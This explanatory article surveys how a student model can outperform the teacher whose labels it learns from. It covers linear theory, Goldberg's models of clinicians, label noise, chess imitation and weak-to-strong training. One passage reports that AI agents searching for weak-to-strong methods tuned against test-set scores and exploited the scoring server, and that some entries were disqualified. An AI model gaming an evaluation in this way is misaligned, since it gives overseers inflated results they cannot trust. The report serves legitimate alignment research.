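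The student in that proof is a linear fit to fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. Its artificial images contain easy patterns, hard patterns or both, much as a picture of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy patterns, so it does no better than chance on images with only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

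When an image contains both an easy and a hard pattern, the teacher usually labels it correctly because of the easy one, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the same image. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach nearly zero error on new images while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their experiments, when training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to about the teacher's level. The proof requires images with both patterns to be common enough, so the student depends on hard patterns appearing often in images that the teacher labels correctly.

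### An error that shrinks to its square

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate precisely how much early stopping can help in one idealised case, the networks that Medvedev and colleagues introduced. They find that, with the right stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. If the true function has a mean square of 1 and the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's error is of the order of 0.0001.

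The square comes from how the teacher's error is distributed. The teacher has the best output weights for its random features, so it is the best linear fit to the true function that those features allow. If its mean squared error is 0.01, its output is 0.99 times the true function plus unrelated patterns. The missing 1% contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 to the squared error, and the unrelated patterns contribute the other 0.0099. A student that learned only the true-function part of these labels would therefore have an error of 0.0001.

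A real student can't isolate the true function so cleanly, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- The student is infinitely wide and starts from zero.
- The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in a very large number of dimensions, d. The result concerns how errors shrink as d grows, so it leaves out constant factors.
- The true function is a single spherical harmonic. These are wave-like patterns on a sphere, sorted by a degree that is higher for patterns that vary faster.
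- The teacher is wide enough to represent a pattern of that degree.
- The random features behave like Gaussian ones with the same correlations. Oliveira and Paquette assume this, and their simulations in up to 28 dimensions agree closely with the resulting formulas.
- Training stops at a suitable time, which depends on the degree of the true function.

For a pattern of degree 2 and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher's error is proportional to 1/d and the student's to 1/d². Medvedev and colleagues had proved that a student in this setting cannot improve on the teacher's error by more than squaring it. That limit applies to a student that starts from zero, but a pretrained student may start much closer to the truth.

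The improvement can be smaller when the target is more complicated. Oliveira and Paquette add a faint degree-4 pattern to the degree-2 one and keep the teacher at d³ neurons, too few to represent degree 4. The teacher's error and the best student's error are then both proportional to 1/d, so the student improves by a constant factor at most. The student can remove patterns that the teacher added by accident, but the labels contain almost no trace of the degree-4 pattern for it to learn. In the dog example, the teacher's labels did contain information about the tails, because tails and faces appeared together.

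Timing can also limit the gain. In another example from the paper, the teacher has d⁵ neurons and can represent both patterns, but the degree-4 pattern is even fainter. By the time the student has learned that pattern, it has also copied some of the teacher's degree-4 errors. The teacher's error is proportional to 1/d³, and the best student's error is proportional to 1/d⁵ instead of 1/d⁶.

### Penalties and limited labels

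A penalty on large coefficients filters errors in a similar way. In ridge regression with penalty strength λ, the student's coefficient is v/(v + λ) times the teacher's in a direction where the inputs have variance v. With λ = 0.1, the student's coefficient is 91% of the teacher's where the variance is 1 and 9% where the variance is 0.01. This helps if the true function depends mostly on the high-variance directions and the teacher's error is spread more evenly.

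Oliveira and Paquette cite work by Moniri and Hassani showing that a student can outperform its teacher in this way through better regularisation, the general name for such restraints. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find a similar effect with no explicit penalty. In a limited number of training steps, their student learns the high-variance directions and learns little along the others, so it copies less of the noise the teacher picked up in training.

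Li and Cai prove that the student's error is guaranteed to split into A and an inherited part only when the student is an exact best fit in a linear class. For other students, such as those trained with a penalty that shrinks coefficients, the teacher's error and the student's own bias can cancel or add up. Suppose the penalty makes the student learn 80% of any slope, the true slope is 1, and the input has mean 0 and variance 1. True labels give the student a slope of 0.8 and an error of 0.04, while labels from a teacher with a slope of 1.25 give it a slope of exactly 1 and no error. If the teacher's slope were 0.8, the student would learn 0.64 and have an error of 0.13, compared with the teacher's 0.04.

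Having few labels can also act as a filter. Zeinalpour and Najafi isolate this effect by fitting a teacher and a student, each with p coefficients, without a penalty or early stopping. If many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly, each model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Once trained, the teacher is a fixed linear function with p coefficients, which include any error from fitting noise in its training data. The student needs only p of the teacher's labels to determine these coefficients and become an exact copy of the teacher.

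When the student is trained on fewer labels than the teacher has coefficients, it recovers only part of those coefficients, and on average it keeps more of them in high-variance directions. If every direction has the same variance, the correct part of the teacher's coefficients and the error in them shrink by the same proportion, so the student can't become more accurate than the teacher. If the variances differ enough, the student can lose a larger share of the error than of the correct part.

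Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated this with 400 coefficients and a teacher fitted to 200 noisy examples. In one setting, the student was worse than the teacher with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, though its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400. In a setting with more noise and a steeper fall in the variances, the student was better with one or two labels, worse with between 3 and about 29, and better again with more. Developers therefore can't assume that the student is worse than the teacher below a single cutoff and better above it.

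Extra teacher labels harm the student only when the limited number of labels is stopping it from learning the teacher's error. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied random feature networks, where the student's width can be the tighter limit, and extra labels then only reduce the noise in the fit. Every improvement over the teacher that they found in these networks required the student to have more features than the teacher, which was not necessary when both fitted the same coefficients.

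### Is the teacher's accuracy a ceiling?

Thiel's claim that a student can at best match its teacher holds for a student that can represent the teacher's function, has unlimited labels and trains until it fits them as well as it can. Such a student reproduces the teacher, so it has the same error.

For a restricted student, the claim is a rule of thumb. The error that the student drops can't exceed the teacher's total error, so a student in a linear class can't be more accurate than the teacher if A is larger than that total. Fast approximations are often in this position because developers choose them for their simplicity. The gaze model in Lewis and Fu's experiment was much less accurate than its teacher even when it was trained on human annotation. They measured average distances, not mean squares, so the formula is only a guide, but the results suggest that the student's own limitations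 far outweighed any gain from dropping the teacher's mistakes. Experiments on weak-to-strong training do the opposite and use a large pretrained student, whose A should be small.

In Pople's case, A may not have been the main obstacle. PM7, which uses simplified equations of the same general kind, matched experiment more closely than Hartree-Fock did on simple organic compounds. But suppose such equations can fit experiment well with one set of parameters and Hartree-Fock well with another. The difference between the two fits is then close to Hartree-Fock's error. In a linear class, the student can represent that difference, so a student fitted to Hartree-Fock would learn most of the error.

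The flexibility that let Dewar correct for missing electron correlation would thus also let a student trained on Hartree-Fock learn to reproduce that omission. The argument is only approximate for these methods, because their energies are not linear in their parameters and CNDO/2 is cruder than PM7. It still supports Thiel's judgement about them, even though other restricted students can become more accurate than their teachers.

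## How random errors average out

The formulas for the student's inherited error assumed unlimited labels, so the teacher's random error had already averaged out. When the teachers are people, random error can be a large part of their total error. A doctor who is tired or distracted may give a different opinion on the same test results from one day to the next. A student fitted to many such opinions can learn how the doctor usually weighs the evidence without learning these fluctuations.

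### Models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements could be more accurate than the clinician. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and had filled in a personality questionnaire that gave scores on 11 scales. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated each patient from least to most psychotic.

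For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the diagnoses at this stage, so each psychologist was a teacher and each regression was a student limited to linear functions. He then measured the accuracy of the psychologists and the regressions by correlating their ratings with the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
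|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Linear model fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than their psychologists when fitted and tested on the same patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

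Modelling a psychologist typically gained only 0.03, however, while fitting the same kind of model to the diagnoses gained another 0.15. Goldberg tested the second model on the same patients he had fitted it to, which overstates its accuracy, but only slightly, because there were 861 patients and only 11 weights.

A correlation also can't detect some errors, such as a constant offset like the one in the first example. If a psychologist rated every patient two steps too high, the correlation would be the same as without that error.

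### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained his results with an equation from the lens model, a framework for studying how people judge something they can't observe from cues that they can. The cues here are the 11 scores, the judge is the psychologist and the outcome is the diagnosis. The equation is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Each symbol is a correlation:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
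- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgements and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how closely the judge follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between these two linear predictions. It is 1 if the judge weighs the cues in the right proportions.
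- C is the correlation between what the two linear predictions leave unexplained, in the outcomes and in the judgements. It is above zero if the judge uses valid information that a linear rule misses.

We can derive the equation by scaling the judgements and the outcomes to a variance of 1 and splitting each into its linear prediction and a residual. The linear prediction of the judgements then has a standard deviation of Rs, and the residual has a standard deviation of √(1−Rs²). The same holds for the outcomes, with Re in place of Rs. The cross terms vanish, as they did when we split the teacher's error, leaving the product of the two linear predictions and the product of the two residuals as the two terms of the equation.

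A linear model of the judge keeps the linear part of the judgements and drops the residual. Its accuracy is G·Re, which is the accuracy the judge would have by following that linear rule perfectly. A linear model fitted to outcomes also corrects the judge's weights, so its accuracy is Re.

Suppose G is 0.8, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45. The model of the judge has an accuracy of 0.56, and the model fitted to outcomes has 0.70. The improvement from 0.45 to 0.56 requires only the judge's own opinions, but reaching 0.70 requires outcomes, because the model of the judge copies the systematic error in the judge's weights.

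If C is 0.3 instead, the second term adds about 0.13 and the judge's accuracy rises to 0.58. This is slightly above the model's 0.56 because the judge uses valid information that the model lacks. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the judge and the model are equally accurate when C is about 0.26.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. A C of about 0.13 would have been enough to match the model, so the two were fairly close in accuracy. Many clinicians at the time believed that combinations of scores mattered more than the individual scores. The positive C suggests that the psychologists got some valid information from such combinations, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

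An Rs below 1 doesn't prove that a judge is inconsistent, because a judge who applied a nonlinear rule with perfect consistency would also have an Rs below 1. Either way, dropping the residual improves accuracy if the residual is unrelated to the outcome.

A linear model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct rule is not linear. Goldberg describes an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The correct rule depended on how the three were combined. After training, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the correct values, while a linear model of those judgements correlated 0.89.

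### Do models of judges usually win?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) compiles lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks. In the larger set, the average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for linear models of the judges. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C.

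These averages agree with Goldberg's finding, but they probably overstate how often a model would outperform its teacher in practice. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G·Re instead of testing models on new cases. Many experimental papers gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which they considered reasonable given how those experiments generated their data. In everyday judgements, people are more likely to have information that the researcher's cues leave out. According to a later analysis, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other effects of study design.

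Karelaia and Hogarth also found that replacing a judge with a model helped more when the outcome was more predictable and the judge less consistent, as the equation implies. It helped less when the judge was experienced or had to work out the cues instead of receiving them as numbers. In these cases, the judge may notice information that the model doesn't receive.

Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, calls a linear model improper if its weights are not those that best predict the outcome. A model of a judge is improper because it uses the judge's own weights. Averaging out the judge's random errors lets the model apply these weights consistently but does not correct them.

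### Labels that are wrong at random

A classifier can also become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Categories can't be averaged like ratings, but the correct category can still be the most common label for each kind of item.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Who Said What* using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images after replacing some of the correct labels with random wrong digits. They replaced the labels only once, before training, so the network was never given the correct label for a mislabeled image.

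| Share of training labels that were wrong | Network's error on new images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

When 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the pictures of a 3 are still labeled 3, while each of the nine wrong digits appears on only about 9% of them. A network that learns these proportions and picks the most likely digit will pick 3. This stops working when 90% of the labels are wrong, because every digit is then equally common. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) reports that accuracy falls very slowly until close to this limit.

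Random errors still make labels less useful. Guan and colleagues estimated by how much, using the mutual information between a label and the correct digit, which measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about that digit. A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044 units of information, compared with 2.3 for a correct label. By this estimate, 60,000 such labels are worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar error. The same formula implies that if labels are right half the time, between four and five such labels are worth one correct label.

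The limit is much lower if a digit's wrong labels are all the same. Suppose every mislabelled 3 is labelled 4. Once more than half of the 3s are mislabelled, 4 is the most common label for a picture of a 3, and training a network on more of these labels only makes it more likely to answer 4.

### Labels that are wrong on particular inputs

Suppose two teachers each mislabel 20% of a set of photographs. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of photograph. The second mislabels every animal seen from behind, which make up 20% of the photographs, and labels the rest correctly. With enough labels, a flexible student of the first teacher can get nearly every photograph right, but a student of the second learns to mislabel animals seen from behind.

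Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Label Noise*. As long as the correct class is still the most likely label for an input, errors only increase the number of labels needed. Collecting more labels doesn't help if a wrong class is more likely.

Suppose the labels are misleading in this way for a share ε of the inputs, and there are K classes. Then no method that uses only those labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε(K−1)/K above the best possible one. With ten classes and misleading labels on 10% of inputs, this gap is 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also show that training on the labels as if they were correct does nearly as well as any method can guarantee.

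In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced errors of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They degraded the photographs, for example by blurring them, and had four image classifiers label the results. They then trained a new network on the original photographs with these labels.

The network's accuracy on clean photographs was within ten percentage points of its labels' accuracy for all nine reported kinds and strengths of degradation, with between 10% and 65% of labels wrong. For example, labels that were 51% correct produced a network that was 61% correct, whereas on the digits, labels that were 50% correct had produced a network that was almost 98% correct. Digits are easier to recognise than photographs, so the kind of error doesn't explain all of this difference.

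In the example with 51% correct labels, the degradation was added visual noise. Many different objects were labeled "frog", and only 24% of the images with that label were actually frogs. Such errors can also cause methods designed for bad labels to fail. One of these methods, Co-Teaching, trains two networks, each on the examples that the other fits most easily, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit. On an existing benchmark with 48% wrong labels, spread more evenly over the classes, it reached an accuracy of 66%. On the labels from the frog example, 49% of which were wrong, it reached 45%, worse than ordinary training.

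Human mistakes are also more harmful than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human annotators' mistakes on CIFAR-10 with artificial mistakes that had the same rates of confusion between classes. Neural networks learned the human mistakes more readily, which the paper attributes to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports a performance difference of up to 6% between the two kinds of label. *AlleNoise* (2024) reports that networks trained on text also memorise real labelling errors more than artificial ones.

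### Several teachers at once

A mistake that one teacher makes consistently may still cancel out if other teachers make different ones. For example, one psychologist may always give too much weight to a certain score and another too little. Each error is systematic for a student trained on that psychologist alone, but the two offset each other when the psychologists' judgments are averaged.

In Goldberg's study, the average rating of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than both the typical psychologist and the typical model. A linear model fitted to that average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. Averaging had already removed much of the random error, so the model had less to remove, and it lost the valid nonlinear information that the psychologists shared. Goldberg notes that averaging is expensive because every psychologist has to rate every patient.

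A student can lessen that problem by learning to predict each teacher's answer. Guan and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again later repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time.

Only a few doctors had graded each image. Training a network on the average of their grades, the usual approach, gave an error rate of 23.8%. Guan and colleagues trained a network with 31 separate outputs, 30 for individual doctors and one for all the others combined. Averaging the 31 predicted opinions reduced the error to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each one reduced it to 20.6%. The reference grades came from a committee of three retina specialists, so these error rates measure disagreement with more careful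 opinion, not with what later happened to the patients.

### A chess model that outplays its teachers

A model that generates moves or text is usually trained to reproduce the whole range of its teachers' choices, not their average. If 40% of players choose a certain move in a position, a perfect imitator also chooses it 40% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such an imitator can't be better than its best teacher. It plays as if it picked a teacher at random for each move, so its expected result is the average of theirs.

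The result can change if the model samples at a low temperature, which works like a vote among the teachers. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. In the usual scheme, the model raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of the teachers find the best move and the other 60% split equally among six bad ones. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near zero it happens almost every time.

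Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained three of them on games from the chess website Lichess, played by people rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue written records of games and received no information about the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

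At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500 at any temperature.

The improvement came mainly from avoiding serious mistakes. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a bad mistake, and if they make different mistakes in the same position, no single mistake is the most common move.

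Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so several players rarely vote on exactly the same position. The model has to treat similar positions alike, so that games from different players count as votes on the same choice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its teachers because stronger players' choices are less varied. They found that variety in common positions fell as the rating limit rose, but with only three models, this is weak evidence. It is also possible that a network of this size can't play much above 1500 without a view of the board, whatever games it learns from.

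They also point out that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. In the example above, the best move wins the vote only because many of the players already choose it.

### Teachers who know different things

Majority voting is one of several ways a student can benefit from having many teachers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three: denoising, selection and generalization. They tested each by training language models on text about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts.

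The chess experiment is an example of denoising, in which the experts' random errors average out. In an experiment with factual questions, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had its own wrong belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1.

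Selection can work even when most experts share the same wrong belief, if those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose 10 lawyers are right about a point of law and 90 other people share a misconception about it. If everyone writes about it once, the wrong answer appears 90 times and the right one 10 times. If each lawyer instead writes about it 20 times, the right answer appears 200 times and becomes the more common one. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, models that learned from experts who each knew 10% or even 1% of the facts reached almost perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

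Generalization means answering a question that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the model has to combine the two facts to say where the founder was born. This was much harder, and the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, which splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

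### Errors that all the teachers share

Suppose many teachers each make errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between any two teachers' errors is ρ. The average of k teachers then has an error variance of 9 × (ρ + (1−ρ)/k). If ρ is zero, the error of the average shrinks towards zero as more teachers are added. If ρ is 0.25, the error of the average of 16 teachers has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and adding more teachers cannot bring it below 1.5.

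Voting can make a shared error worse. Suppose that 60% of chess players fall for the same trap in a certain position and 40% find the best move. A model trained to imitate them plays the best move 40% of the time when it samples at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, it plays the mistake almost every time because that is the most common move.

Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about what a piece of information is worth, a model of those judges will reproduce them.

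His own data suggest that the psychologists shared many of their errors. If their mistakes in weighing the scores had been unrelated, averaging 29 of them should have brought G, the measure of correct weighting, close to 1, but it rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. Their averaged ratings were more consistent than a typical psychologist's (Rs rose from 0.77 to 0.89) but were based on much the same wrong weights.

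Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses. Accuracy was unrelated to how consistently a psychologist followed a linear rule. Agreement with the group was not a reliable guide either. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group's average rating. Models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse, and it was impossible to tell which without the diagnoses.

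## Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Averaging can't remove an error that all the teachers share, but a student with relevant prior training sometimes can. In the earlier example, a teacher mislabels every animal seen from behind, and a flexible student with no prior training learns to do the same. If the student has already learned from other photographs to recognise animals from any angle, it can fit most of the labels by naming the animal, but it has to learn the teacher's mistakes as exceptions. If training stops before it learns them, the student labels animals seen from behind correctly.

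Large AI models acquire this kind of knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text or to find regularities in unlabelled images. In what researchers call elicitation, the teacher's labels then mainly train the student to report a particular distinction it can already make.

### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far elicitation can go. They worked at OpenAI on the problem that people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. Since no such systems existed to experiment on, they let a small model stand in for the person and a large one for the system:

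1. They trained a small pretrained model on true labels for a task. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, and they trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

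A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as it would be if trained on true labels. If the student is less accurate than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test photographs. The students were output layers fitted on top of networks that had learned from images without any labels. With the first network, the student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true ones. These are gains of 4.1 and 7.1 points over AlexNet, so the PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 0.58. With a more powerful network, the student reached 64.2% and 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because true labels would have improved it much more.

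The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, converted to yes-or-no questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
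| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The last task is reward modelling. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then train a chatbot to score well on it, so this task is the closest to how they use human judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded from the poor result that the usual training on human feedback would probably work badly for systems much more capable than people.

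Another method in the same paper makes the student rely more on its own knowledge by mixing the teacher's label with the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With equal weights, the new target is 0.65, which favours "yes". On the language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the student was only a little larger than its teacher, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

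Other remedies helped in chess and reward modelling, though no remedy worked on every task. In chess, the remedy was to train a chain of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR.

### Students at different stages of pretraining

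If the improvement comes from what the student learned in pretraining, a student with little pretraining should not improve on its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on two language models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers saved hundreds of versions during pretraining. For each version, they fitted an output layer to labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The tasks were to predict which reply is more helpful or more harmless.

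The earliest versions did not beat the teacher. Later ones did, but with further pretraining their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues attribute this limit to errors in the teacher's labels. They also found that the versions most accurate after training on weak labels were those from which an output layer could best predict the right answer.

These results are good evidence that pretraining matters a great deal when a language model outperforms a weak teacher. However, the random feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues outperform their weak teachers without any pretraining.

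### AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a far higher PGR on preference prediction, the task with the worst results in 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had 4 billion.

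Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- training on all of the teacher's labels;
- training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about;
- drawing out the student's own answers without any labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best PGR they reached was 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days, each starting from a different vague suggestion. They came up with methods, ran the training, shared their findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

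The students never trained on true labels, but true labels influenced the choice of method. The server used the test set's true labels to calculate every PGR it returned, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept whichever run scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set effectively became a tuning set. The 0.97 is therefore probably higher than the method would score on fresh examples, even though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught exploiting the scoring.

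Anthropic ran a fairer test by applying the agents' two best methods to other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. It adjusted the methods' settings but not their design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned methods' PGR on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much worse for code.

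### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' simple methods trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached 0.68. Another method, which reached 0.93, included a stage that used no labels and trained the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped.

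A method with a PGR of 0.78 combines the teacher's labels with the student's own opinion:

1. It asks the untrained student which of two replies, A or B, is better. It repeats the question with several wordings and in both orders. The average answer is the student's prior opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
2. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example. The error rates can depend on the teacher's confidence, on the student's opinion and its stability, and on whether the two agree. There are no true labels to count errors with, so the method looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
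3. It combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which gives a corrected probability that A is better.
4. It trains the student on these corrected labels.
5. It uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again and corrects the labels once more. It goes through two such rounds of training and correction.

Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better, but the teacher picks B. On pairs of this kind, the method estimates that the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is. The corrected probability that A is better is then

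(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36, or about 67%

so the new label overrules the teacher. If the teacher were more reliable on such pairs, picking B 95% of the time when B is better and only 5% when A is, the probability would be 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, and the teacher's choice would stand. If the student had no opinion and gave A a 50% chance, the label would follow the teacher in both cases.

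The method therefore needs a student whose own predictions are informative. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's prior predictions, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had obtained these predictions by making the model answer with a single letter. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, but they did not test this.

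Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correction method. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested on a production model.

### Borrowing true labels from another task

Two other approaches use some true labels, though mostly not for the task the student is learning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) try to remove the teacher's wrong labels before training the student. Using a large set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, they train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activity at the end of that answer. They then apply the network to other sets of multiple-choice questions and train the student only on the labels it rates most likely to be right.

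These are average accuracies on five such sets:

| Model | Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters teaching 14 billion) | OLMo2 (1 billion teaching 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

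Filtering brought both students to about the accuracy they reached with the same number of true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure this as "recovery", which uses the untrained student's accuracy as its baseline instead of the teacher's. For OLMo2, filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96%. The PGR rose only from 0.83 to 0.99, because the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 without training. A student can therefore have a high PGR after learning almost nothing from its teacher, and the recovery figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.97.

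In chess, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student did better on filtered weak labels than on true ones, solving 44.1% of test puzzles compared with 39.9%. Its teacher solved 6.9%. The two training sets contained different puzzles, because the filter favoured easier ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but used the official solutions as labels, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles rather than the weak labels. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student did far better with true labels, solving 54.5% compared with 41.5%.

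The chess filter had been trained on labelled puzzles from the same collection. Filters transferred well between data sets with the same format but poorly between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead train a 14-billion-parameter student to estimate whether it can answer a given question, by comparing its answers with the correct ones on ARC, a set of school science questions. On a new task, the student trains on its own answer when this estimate is above 80%. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, mixed slightly with the labels of similar questions.

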